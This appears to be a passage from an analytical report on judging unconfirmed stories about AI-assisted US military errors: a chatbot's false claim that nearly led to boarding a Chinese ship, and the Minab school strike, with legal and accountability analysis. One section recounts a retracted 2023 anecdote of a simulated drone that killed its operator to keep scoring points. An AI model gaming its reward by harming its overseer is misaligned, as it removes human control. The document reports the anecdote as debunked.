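= (0.90 × 0.70) / (0.90 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.30) ≈ 0.78

The reader's belief in the report rises from 70% to about 78%. A denial would have lowered it to about 37%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has counted how often the Pentagon denies true and false stories.

If officials are equally likely to stay silent about true and false stories, their silence leaves the reader's belief at 70%. This may be nearly the case for stories about secret intelligence. If officials deny only 4% of false stories about intelligence and 1% of true ones, their silence raises a 70% belief to just under 71%. The Musk story was different because it concerned a meeting at the Pentagon, which officials could discuss without revealing a source.

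Official silence could make a story slightly less likely to be true if officials were quicker to deny embarrassing true stories than harmless false ones. Whether silence makes a story more or less likely depends on how the particular press office behaves, which outsiders mostly have to guess.

CNN got no reply, AFP got no immediate reply and The Daily Beast got a refusal. These responses should count only once, because all three probably followed from a single decision to say nothing about the ship. A reader who applied the first calculation separately to each response would reach 89%, but would probably be counting the same decision three times.

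Officials also find it hard to deny only part of a story. Suppose US forces did nearly board a Chinese ship, but the false claim came from a bad translation in Hawaii, not from the chatbot. Correcting the report would confirm the near-boarding, so an official who wanted to protect the operation would have to leave the mistake uncorrected. The lack of a denial is therefore particularly weak evidence about what the AI did.

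### The case for refusing to comment

Officials have a good reason to refuse to comment even when a story is false. If they denied every false story and refused to comment only on true ones, each refusal would confirm the story. To protect real secrets, they have to refuse in both cases. The phrase "neither confirm nor deny" became known in the 1970s through the Glomar Explorer, a ship the CIA had used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine.

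The chatbot in the Chinese ship episode reportedly used secret signals intelligence. If the Pentagon confirmed the episode and named the ship, China could check who had called or written to the ship's owner and crew, and perhaps work out which messages the United States had intercepted. An admission might also have started a public quarrel with Beijing in the same month that the two presidents met.

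But the policy covers much more than those secrets. The department could say that an analyst had distributed a false claim from a chatbot, and describe any rule it had since changed, while leaving out the ship, the date and the intercepts. Other offices that use similar tools would benefit from knowing. China would still learn that the United States had planned to board one of its ships, but CNN had already reported this, though with less authority than an official statement.

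Refusing to comment also spares the department embarrassment. An official may give the same refusal to protect an intercept or a career, so readers can't tell the motive from the wording. Secrecy rules are easier to defend if someone outside the department, with the necessary clearance, can check the reason for a refusal.

### How earlier statements held up

Officials can be wrong even when they speak confidently and on the record. On August 29, 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul hit a car that the military said was carrying explosives. Central Command cited large secondary explosions as evidence, and three days after the strike General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it "righteous". The New York Times then found that the driver worked for a US aid group and had probably been carrying water containers. On September 17, Central Command admitted that the strike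 was a mistake and had killed ten civilians, including seven children.

The officials who defended the strike may well have believed what they said, but they relied largely on the surveillance and reports that had led to it, so their confirmation was not an independent check. The newspaper's reporters, by contrast, could talk to the driver's relatives and colleagues and look at what was in the yard. An official who confirmed the ship story today might, too, be repeating an internal summary, so it would be worth asking what the official had seen.

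Press reports can be wrong in a similar way, even with a named source. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who worked on AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated drone. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying missile sites and killed its operator because the operator kept forbidding strikes. Many news outlets repeated the story. Hamilton then said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment, and the Air Force denied running any such simulation.

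Hamilton was senior, well placed and on the record, and the first reports quoted him accurately, but they cited no one who had seen the simulation or its results. It is much more likely that the event never happened than that he withdrew a true story under pressure. The Air Force's denial was broad enough that a single engineer with a log file could have disproved it, and nobody is known to have done so.

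In other cases the mundane official explanation is right. In July 2026, the Pentagon's Chief Technology Office posted a photograph of an officer using Gemini. The prompt appeared to ask for help building an agent "to create a WAR". IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Under Fire After US Defence Department Caught Asking AI Chatbot* reports that an unnamed official told Newsweek the letters stood for Weekly Action Report. Newsweek could not verify the last word of the prompt from the image.

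The explanation is still almost certainly correct. Several people on X had suggested that the letters stood for a weekly activity report, and the office had posted the picture to advertise agents that automate reporting and prepare briefings. A public relations team is unlikely to have chosen a photograph of someone asking a chatbot to start a war. An unnamed source's claim is more believable when it is ordinary and fits the other evidence.

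The denials of the Musk story are harder to judge, because publishing a story about a future event can help prevent it. Musk visited the Pentagon, and officials said the meeting was about innovation and efficiency. The next month, Axios reported that a briefing on China had been planned and that Trump had told his staff to stop it. If that is right, The New York Times was correct about the plan, and Hegseth was correct that the actual meeting did not cover war plans.

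Four cases are far too few to replace the made-up percentages in the Bayesian example. They are also a skewed sample, because they are famous, and routine denials that turn out to be accurate seldom attract much attention.

### The delayed Minab inquiry

Within ten weeks of the Kabul strike, the Air Force's inspector general presented his main findings to reporters, although the full report stayed classified. The inquiry into Minab began in March 2026, and the Pentagon had published no findings by early December.

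*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, an October Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, reports that officials said the inquiry had been all but complete for several months. A Pentagon official, speaking for the department, told Bloomberg that the investigation was ongoing and that there were "no updates to announce at this time". Both statements could be true if, for example, the inquiry had a finished draft but no final signature.

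Some delays are legitimate, because staff have to remove classified details and officers blamed in the report may have a right to respond before it comes out. Delaying it because of an election is not legitimate. But the claim that Hegseth's advisers planned to do this comes from unnamed sources, and The Straits Times also reported that nobody had made a final decision on timing. The November 3 election passed without a release, which fits the advisers' reported plan to wait until after the election "at the earliest", but would also fit a slow review unrelated to the election.

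The argument for secrecy is weaker in the Minab case than in the ship episode. Iran already knows which building the missiles hit, when, and with what weapon. The report may contain secrets about how Maven works or how the target database is organized, but officials could remove those and still explain why nobody corrected the school's label.

A defense bill in the House would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. But the 30 days don't begin while the department describes the inquiry as ongoing. A deadline counted from the strike would avoid this problem. The Senate's draft is also meant to compel the report's release, and in October negotiators were still working on a final text.

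Readers can learn little about the findings from the delay. Officials have more reason to postpone a damaging report than a flattering one, but Bloomberg's sources had already described damaging findings. Readers know roughly what the inquiry is said to have found, though they can't check how strong its evidence was.

### Many articles from one report

Dozens of outlets covered the Chinese ship, but their accounts lead back to Lillis and Cohen, so the story can look better supported than it is. The Daily Beast added the Pentagon's refusal to comment and some remarks Cohen made on CNN's television channel. Even the Chinese newspaper Global Times relied on CNN. Its article quotes two Chinese analysts on AI safety, but no Chinese official or shipowner.

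China's silence is easy to explain, because the boarding never happened and the crew may have noticed only a passing aircraft. In 1993, by contrast, US forces followed the Yinhe for weeks, which gave the Chinese government much to complain about.

A letter from three Democratic senators is at most weak evidence that CNN's report is true, even though one of them, Mark Warner, has access to secrets as the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee. The text quoted in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* refers to "a public report" and a "potential AI-hallucination". The senators might have worded it this way even if they had known more, since they can't reveal classified information. Warner would have risked looking foolish if he had known the story was wrong, but the letter appeared within two days of CNN's report, and he may not have had time to find out.

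No second newsroom appears to have published an account from its own sources. This counts slightly against the story, because other reporters had good reason to look for the same people. Suppose another outlet had a 30% chance of confirming a true story by December and a 2% chance of wrongly confirming a false one. The lack of confirmation then lowers the 78% from the earlier example to about 71%, which cancels nearly all of the increase from the Pentagon's silence.

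The story also became more violent as people retold it. CNN described a planned boarding. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* opens by saying the military nearly decided to "attack" the ship, but later says the military nearly came to "apprehend" it. Sommer (2026), a Bluesky user, reposted a newsletter that described a military strike instead of a boarding.

| CNN's account | Retold as | Where |
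|---|---|---|
| US forces prepared to board a ship | They nearly attacked it | Engadget |
| The same | A nearly triggered "military strike" | Sommer |
| The same | A nearly triggered "military invasion" of the vessel | TechRadar |
| The cargo was supposedly components of a nuclear weapons program | The ship supposedly had "nuclear arms on board" | TechRadar |
| The false report "almost started a war" | It almost started World War III | The New Republic |

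The newsletter may have got the idea of a "strike" from the senators' letter, which correctly described an interdiction but also warned about "kinetic action" against a nuclear-armed adversary. "Kinetic" is military jargon for the use of force, and readers often take it to mean bombs. The newsletter also said that the Minab strike killed nearly 200 people, whereas Airwars identified at least 157 by name.

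TechRadar, like The Indian Express, attributed one source's two remarks to two people. Other outlets were more careful. Hindustan Times kept an "if true" when discussing why the episode mattered, and The Maritime Executive called the result "merely a misuse of resources" because officials had caught the error in time.

The difference between a boarding and an attack matters because a missile would probably have killed Chinese sailors. Exaggeration also makes the story easier to dismiss. If a reporter asked whether the United States had nearly attacked a Chinese ship, an official could truthfully answer no, and many readers would conclude that CNN had invented the story.

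### Working rules, applied to the ship

The first rule is to attribute each claim to whoever made it. "The military almost started a war with China" sounds like an established fact, while "one unnamed source told CNN that the report almost started a war" lets a reader judge how reliable the claim is. Attribution is important in a briefing or a law, even though the extra words are awkward in a headline.

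It also helps to count the people who learned of an event independently rather than the articles about it. CNN's four sources for the planned interception could amount to anywhere from one to four independent sources, depending on how each learned of it, which CNN presumably knows. Reporters could help readers by saying whether a source took part in an event, read a document about it or heard about it afterward. This usually reveals less about the source's identity than a job title would.

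Whether an event happened and why it happened need to be judged separately. The four sources support the claim that US forces planned to intercept a ship. To support the claim that a chatbot caused the mistake, someone must have compared its answer with the original intelligence, and far fewer people would have done that. A person who can reliably report that aircraft took off can still be wrong about why a language model gave a wrong answer.

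Finally, anyone who judges an unconfirmed story should say what would change their judgment, preferably before new evidence arrives. Otherwise they can too easily treat a denial as proof of a cover-up and silence as proof of guilt, so that nothing could count against the story.

The table applies these rules to the main claims about the ship, all labeled "reported by unnamed sources". "Likely" and "very likely" have the same meanings as in Intelligence Community Directive 203, where "very likely" is the next step above "likely" and means 80% to 95%. The ratings are rough judgments and can't be calculated from the published facts.

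| Claim | Judgment | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| US forces planned to intercept a Chinese ship | Very likely | Up: a second newsroom with its own sources. Down: a specific denial from a named official, or a correction by CNN |
| A boarding team was getting ready and aircraft were in the air | Likely | Up: flight records or a participant's account. Down: evidence that the aircraft were on a routine patrol |
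| The cargo had nothing to do with nuclear weapons | Likely | Up: the manifest and an inspection in port. Down: evidence that officials canceled the boarding only because they were unsure |
| A chatbot introduced the false claim | Likely, but less so than the planned interception | Up: the saved conversation. Down: the same claim in the original intelligence from Hawaii |
| The analyst used AI again to write the intelligence report | Likely | Up: the document's editing history. Down: a draft that the analyst wrote by hand |
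| The episode "almost started a war" | Unclear, because it depends on how China would have reacted | Up: a Chinese warship close by, with orders to protect the vessel. Down: a ship with no Chinese flag or crew |
| Similar hallucinations have occurred elsewhere in US intelligence | Very likely for errors in general, unknown for canceled operations | A published count that separates errors caught in draft from those that reached commanders |

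The rating for the chatbot's role is based on CNN's report that officials traced the mistake to the chatbot when they looked again. The rating would be higher if any of CNN's sources were known to have seen the chatbot's answer.

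## Who is responsible for an AI-assisted error

A full account of what a chatbot or a database contributed to an error would not settle who should answer for it. Several parties contributed to the two US cases: analysts, supervisors, commanders, the leaders who set the pace and reduced the checks, the software suppliers and the state. A fair way to compare their responsibility is to ask what each controlled and could have known at the time. Answering for an error can mean anything from a reprimand to a prison sentence, and someone may deserve a reprimand without having committed a crime.

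### From the analyst to the defense secretary

The analyst in the ship episode chose the question, decided whether to open the sources, and used AI again to write the intelligence report. By spring 2026, anyone who used a chatbot at work could have known that its answers are sometimes false. That makes the analyst partly responsible on almost any view. How responsible depends on facts nobody has reported, such as the deadline and whether anyone had taught the analyst to check a chatbot's sources.

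Organizations are tempted to blame only the analyst. After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six other employees. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has called people in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash, because they take the blame for a system they had limited control over. Dismissing the analyst would leave a successor with the same chatbot and deadlines. Still, it is careless to pass on a grave claim without reading the evidence for it, whether or not a chatbot was involved.

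If a supervisor reviewed the report, they could have held it back until the analyst produced the documents. If the office let analysts distribute reports without review, whoever set that policy is more to blame than a supervisor who missed one error, because the lack of review affected every report.

The commander controlled the operation and could have asked for the manifest at any point. But the intelligence report looked ordinary, and as far as anyone has reported, commanders did not know a chatbot had helped write it. The commanders who approved the Minab target have a weaker defense if CNN's sources are right that senior officers approved some old records despite warnings. They would have known the information was old, though not that this building was a school.

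Hegseth and the White House could not have known about one building either. But they controlled the schedule, the number of staff and how much weight commanders gave to speed, and they could have foreseen that more targets and fewer reviewers would mean more mistakes. In May 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general reported on the cuts to the civilian-harm program. According to *Kelly, Warren, Colleagues Press Hegseth on Pentagon Gutting Civilian Protection Efforts*, published by Senator Kelly's office, the inspector general found that the department had put service members and civilians at risk and had potentially violated federal law. That summary comes from Hegseth's political opponents, though the inspector general is part of his own department. Several administrations share the fault for the old target database because they left it in use.

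### Palantir's contract and what Maven's users expected

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault at Minab. According to the Los Angeles Times, two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts also said the government keeps primary responsibility for the quality of the information in Maven, but that users often come to understand such tools in ways that differ from the contract.

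The contract made the government responsible for checking for old data, but some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag it. If a targeteer skips the check because the software supposedly does it, and the supplier leaves it out because the contract gives it to the government, nobody does it and each can blame the other afterward. The contract may settle who pays, but it does little to stop a tired officer from assuming that a screen with no warnings means the data is current.

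Palantir's position is partly reasonable. A company can't know whether an Iranian building is a barracks, and the government would not want a supplier deciding that. But a supplier controls what its screens show, what its training covers and how its salespeople describe the product. Several former senior officers work for Palantir, and some of them have high-level clearances and maintain the software inside Centcom's headquarters in Tampa. They were in a good position to notice what users expected of the software. No one has reported that they noticed, but if they did, Palantir should have corrected the misunderstanding.

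Under the US Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a military supplier can usually avoid liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not. The case concerned a helicopter's escape hatch, and its test would be harder to apply to software that changes every few weeks. Courts have also blocked many combat-related claims against contractors.

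After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. The addition shows that such a check was technically possible within months, but it doesn't prove that Maven was defective before. US courts generally refuse to treat a later repair as proof of negligence, partly because suppliers would otherwise hesitate to make repairs. The function also gives users a better reason to rely on Maven, so the next contract should state which conflicts in the intelligence it can and can't find.

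The supplier of the chatbot in the ship episode is unknown. Commercial suppliers commonly warn users that answers may be wrong. Such a warning is fair notice, but it does not identify which answers to doubt.

### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified it, but customary law, which binds states through general practice, imposes a similar duty. Human Rights Watch applies that duty to the war in Iran.

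"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones, so a crew under missile attack is required to do less checking than a staff with weeks to study a naval base. Software also changes what is feasible. If a program can compare 1,000 targets with public maps overnight, a commander has less excuse for skipping the comparison. And if staff rely on a program to verify targets, someone has to find out how well it works. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) argues that the duty to verify must include precautions to ensure that the AI system itself is accurate and reliable. This seems right, since an officer who relied on an informant would have to consider the informant's record.

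A commander can comply with this duty and still hit the wrong building. The best-known precedent concerns Lothar Rendulic, a German general who ordered the destruction of houses in northern Norway in 1944 because he wrongly believed Soviet troops were close behind him. In 1948, a US tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of this charge because he had acted on an honest judgment of the facts as they appeared to him, though it convicted him of other charges. Several states have since added that the information a commander relies on must come from all sources reasonably available at the time. This matters for AI-assisted targeting because a commander who never asked for a recent photograph can hardly excuse an error by saying they hadn't seen one.

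A breach of the duty is not automatically a war crime, since many violations of the law of war are not crimes at all (Rona 2026, *The Iranian School Strike*). They still make the state responsible, but convicting a person requires proof of that person's state of mind. Lawyers disagree over whether recklessness, meaning knowingly taking an unjustified risk, is enough. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, argued in April that it may be. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* goes further, treating gross failures to verify a target as evidence of recklessness or even intent. It argues that the failure at Minab was so obvious that targeteers could hardly deny having accepted the risk. That goes too far on the public evidence, because nobody has shown that any targeteer who worked on the site had seen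 the playground or the 2019 remark.

Military discipline has a lower threshold. Orenstein (2026), in *When Intelligence Fails*, proposes using Article 92 of the US military's criminal code, which covers dereliction of duty. In the passage quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab revisited* (2026), he explains that a prosecutor would need to prove only that an officer had a legal duty and culpably neglected it. Even such a prosecution would depart from recent practice. After a US gunship killed 42 people at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military disciplined 16 people and charged none of them with a crime.

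### The UN finding on Minab

The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which the UN Human Rights Council created in 2022, published its report on September 17, 2026. Its main conclusion, in paragraph 126, was that it had reasonable grounds to think the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime by the United States. The mission also notes there that the United States had not answered its requests for information or published the results of its own inquiry. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) reproduces the paragraph.

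The mission found that the school building "was the intended point of impact", according to NHPR's *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran* (2026), which rules out a stray missile or damage from a strike on the base next door. The Times of Israel's *UN mission* reports the mission's conclusion that the failure to update the databases and confirm the building's use "went beyond mere negligence", because US forces fired while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The mission listed the murals, school signs and playground, all visible in public material before the attack.

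The finding does not depend on what Maven did, because if staff failed to verify the building, the United States is responsible whether they relied on a program, a database or one another. The finding is therefore more robust than most of what the press has argued about AI's role, although its standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe", is well below what a criminal court requires.

The argument about recklessness is weaker, because it depends on who knew what. An analyst had noticed the changes to the site in 2019, and senior commanders reportedly knew in 2026 that some records were old, but nobody is known to have had both pieces of information. A state can be responsible for what its staff knew collectively, but a criminal court has to convict a particular person.

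It also depends on how one measures the risk. Suppose 1% of the entries on a list of 1,000 targets describe buildings that have since become civilian, and the errors are independent. A commander who approves the whole list without further checks takes a 1% risk with each building, but the chance of hitting at least one civilian building is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99996

Few people would call a 1% risk of hitting a civilian building substantial when attacking a single military target in war. Over a long enough list of targets, the same risk makes hitting at least one civilian building almost certain, which is hard to call anything but substantial. The law mostly judges attacks one at a time, which suits a commander choosing a single target better than one approving a list that software has helped to make very long.

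Critics, including lawyers who thought the strike unlawful, also objected to the mission's choice of crime. The Opinio Juris article calls the war-crimes analysis unconvincing, even though it treats the whole US-Israeli attack on Iran as an act of aggression. *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026) says the mission could have said more to make its case. An indiscriminate attack usually means one that its planners did not aim at a specific military target, yet the mission found that the missiles hit exactly what US forces had aimed at. The attack could still be called indiscriminate because nobody confirmed what the building was, but that claim needed a fuller argument.

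US officials rejected the report without discussing its evidence about the school. The Pentagon declined to comment on an outside organization's report and said its own investigation was continuing. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly said the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes. The State Department said the administration had withdrawn from the council and gave the findings no credibility, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The council's reputation is a poor reason to ignore public satellite images. The report also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity, which makes it difficult to dismiss as advocacy for Tehran.

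In law, the state is the easiest party to hold responsible. Under the Hague Convention of 1907, which the United States has ratified, a warring state is responsible for everything its armed forces do and must pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. The state can't defend itself by blaming a program or a contractor. Bringing a claim to court is much harder. The International Court of Justice can hear a claim against the United States only with some form of US consent. The International Criminal Court tries individuals, and neither the United States nor Iran has joined it. Iran could accept that court's jurisdiction over these events, but doing so would probably expose its own officials to prosecution.

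In practice, governments have negotiated payments. The United States paid China $28 million for the damage to its embassy in Belgrade and $4.5 million to the victims and their families. In 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of people killed on the airliner that the USS Vincennes had shot down, without admitting legal liability. In both cases, the governments had reasons to repair relations.

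### When a warship may board a foreign ship

In peacetime, a merchant ship on the high seas is normally subject only to the country whose flag it flies. Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows a foreign warship to board if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship is engaged in piracy, slave trading or unauthorized broadcasting, that it has no nationality, or that it actually has the same nationality as the warship. Carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program is not one of the listed grounds. The United States has not joined the convention but accepts these rules as customary international law.

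A navy that suspects such a cargo therefore needs another legal ground, usually the flag state's consent. Some countries with large shipping registers, such as Panama and Liberia, have agreements with the United States that speed up requests to board, but China does not. The UN Security Council can also authorize inspections, but its 2010 resolution on cargo bound for Iran provided for high-seas inspections only with the flag state's consent. If the boarding had taken place in peacetime and the ship flew the Chinese flag, it would probably have been unlawful without China's agreement, even if the intelligence report had been accurate.

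A country at war, however, may stop and search neutral merchant ships outside neutral waters if it reasonably suspects them of carrying contraband, meaning goods bound for the enemy and useful in war. It may also capture ships that break a blockade if it has announced the blockade, enforces it effectively and applies it to every country's ships. US forces could therefore have had a legal ground in spring 2026, depending on the ship's location and destination, neither of which is public.

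In wartime, a false intelligence report can make a boarding look lawful. A boarding requires reasonable suspicion, so a commander who honestly relies on a normal-looking report may meet that standard even if the cargo is harmless. Whether the suspicion is reasonable should depend on how the whole force formed it. Otherwise a navy could make a boarding lawful by keeping evidence from its commander. If a peacetime search under Article 110 finds nothing, and the ship did nothing to justify the suspicion, its owner must receive compensation for any loss. In wartime, a navy that had good reasons for its suspicion may owe the owner nothing.

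Because officials canceled the boarding, nobody interfered with the ship, so there was very probably no breach of the law of the sea. The duty to verify targets would not have applied, since it covers attacks and a boarding without violence isn't one. If the operation had been a planned strike, Article 57 would have required commanders to cancel it once it became apparent that the target was civilian. A near-miss can therefore comply with the law, even if only narrowly.

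Under US military law, dereliction of duty does not require anyone to be hurt. If the analyst was in the military, and orders or training required analysts to check their sources, a prosecutor could argue that distributing the report was culpable neglect. The lack of a single set of guidelines on AI would make the duty harder to prove. A civilian analyst would be more likely to face discipline at work than a trial. Pasting secret intercepts into an unclassified chatbot could be an offense in itself, but nobody has reported that this happened.

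### Does AI leave nobody to blame?

Some philosophers have argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, reasoned that people can fairly be blamed only for what they can foresee and control, and that the makers and users of a learning machine cannot fully do either. Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to weapons that choose their own targets. He argued that the programmer may have warned of the weapon's limits, the commander could not predict its choice, and punishing the machine would be meaningless. He concluded that using such weapons would be wrong because someone must be answerable for deaths in war.

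Part of this fits the Chinese ship. No engineer wrote the false claim about the cargo, and the analyst could not have predicted it.

People are often responsible for a foreseeable kind of harm even when they couldn't have foreseen the particular case. A hospital that stops testing donated blood can't know which patient it will infect, but it is still responsible for the infection. The analyst and the department could both have foreseen that a chatbot would sooner or later state something false about something important. The software in these cases also only advised. People chose to use it, decided which checks to skip, and ordered the preparations. Orenstein argues that a targeting officer, a lawyer or a commander must remain accountable at the point of approval. Human Rights Watch's *US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform, Accountability* (2026) quotes Sarah Yager, the group's Washington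 director, as saying that the Minab attack "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake".

This reply is convincing, but it can be unfair to the person who approves. If an officer could not see the underlying evidence, naming them as the accountable human fills the gap only on paper. More of the blame then belongs to whoever designed a procedure that required the officer to sign without seeing that evidence.

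When many people were involved, each can also offer the excuse that the outcome would have been the same without their mistake. This is usually false if the checks used separate evidence. At Minab, a corrected database entry, a proper look at recent pictures or an effective civilian-harm review could each have prevented the strike. But the excuse is often true when several reviewers read the same misleading document, because a more careful reader would have found nothing. Checks that share a source therefore weaken accountability as well as safety.

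The gap in these cases is mostly in information. Enough people could fairly bear some blame, but outsiders don't know who they are, what they had read or what their superiors had told them.

### The demands for an inquiry

Members of Congress began asking about Minab within two weeks of the strike. Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth the day after The New York Times reported the first findings to ask whether a human had verified the target, according to Common Dreams. On March 27, a group of senators asked Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, for a bipartisan investigation with a report and a public hearing (Senator Warnock's office's *Final Letter to SASC on Iran Civilian Casualties* (2026)). After the inspector general reported on the civilian-harm cuts, lawmakers sent Hegseth 20 questions, with answers due by July 9. They also asked why the department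 had not cooperated with the inspector general, ProPublica reported.

The ship episode led to wider demands in September. Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons wrote to Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, asking that inspectors general investigate both the ship and Minab with unrestricted access. They also asked whether AI-assisted targeting had failed in other serious, undisclosed cases, according to Gulf News' *Senators demand full access for watchdogs to review AI use*. The last request is the most useful in any of the letters, because it could produce a count of errors that does not depend on leaks.

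Elsewhere, the senators write that strong professional rules should ensure that no distributed intelligence contains errors made by AI. This standard is less realistic, because no organization can guarantee it. An organization can commit to having a person compare each important claim with its source, and an inspector could verify that this was done.

On October 29, Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia wrote to President Trump, mainly about his reported use of the chatbot Grok for advice on presidential decisions. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that they cited the school and the ship as examples of misuse and asked for a closed briefing by November 11. They raised the possibility that the military had killed schoolchildren on "the faulty advice of an AI chatbot". No published account of Minab supports that suggestion, and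 repeating it makes the real criticisms easier to dismiss.

| Request or review | Date in 2026 | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Senators' letter to Wicker | March 27 | A committee investigation and public hearing on Minab |
| Lawmakers' 20 questions to Hegseth | Answers due July 9 | Cuts to civilian-harm staff |
| Inspector general's follow-up | Began June 29 | Earlier recommendations on AI, including Maven |
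| Letter from Warner, Reed and Coons | September | Inspectors general to investigate the ship, Minab and undisclosed failures |
| Letter from Raskin and Garcia | October 29 | A briefing on AI use in the White House and past incidents |
| House and Senate defense bills | Still in negotiation in October | Release of the Minab report |

None of the letters was known to have led to a public investigation, hearing or answer by early December. The senior Democrats who signed the September and October letters did not chair their committees and could not force the administration to reply. Private briefings may have taken place.

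The Pentagon's inspector general had already examined Maven. DoW Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) lists a joint evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had integrated the system, dated February 10, 18 days before the strike. That evaluation is classified, so outsiders don't know whether it contained warnings about old data or users' expectations. If it did, the department had notice of the problem before the war, and it matters who read the evaluation.

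The follow-up is unlikely to settle who was responsible in either case. It is meant to check whether the department has carried out recommendations from five earlier evaluations, two of which concern quantum technology. The planned locations do not include Centcom or Special Operations Command Pacific, although the inspector general may add others.

The defense bills would do more for Minab than a letter can, because a law is binding. But the House provision would send the final report to a committee without making it public. The provisions on the Minab report also would not cover the ship. The investigation's independence is in question too, because Admiral Brad Cooper, who ordered it, heads the command that carried out the strike. The Pentagon has since moved the inquiry to a higher level, and Cooper told Congress in May that he was committed to transparency.

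### Why near-misses escape these routes

Almost everything known about Minab became public because people died there. Parents could give names, video of a Tomahawk appeared within days, and satellite companies had pictures of the school. UN investigators had people to interview. The crew of the Chinese ship may never have learned of the near-miss, so there is nobody to complain to a newspaper or hire a lawyer. Because no one boarded the ship, its owner has no loss to claim. China could have protested only after CNN reported what kind of operation had been averted, and even then it would not have had the ship's name.

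US law requires the Pentagon to report each year on civilians killed or injured in its operations, but that count would not include a canceled boarding. A Pentagon directive on intelligence oversight also requires staff to report "significant or highly sensitive" matters, including some that could affect foreign relations, even if nobody broke the law. The ship episode seems to meet that standard, but it is unclear whether anyone filed a report, since those reports stay inside the government.

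The chat with the AI may be the evidence most easily lost. According to FedScoop, the National Archives says agencies should keep AI inputs and outputs as records when staff rely on them to make decisions or conduct official business, but each agency decides when a conversation meets that test. Investigators would have an obvious reason to preserve the chat after a strike on a school, but if a planned boarding never took place, an office might treat the chat as an analyst's working notes and delete it.
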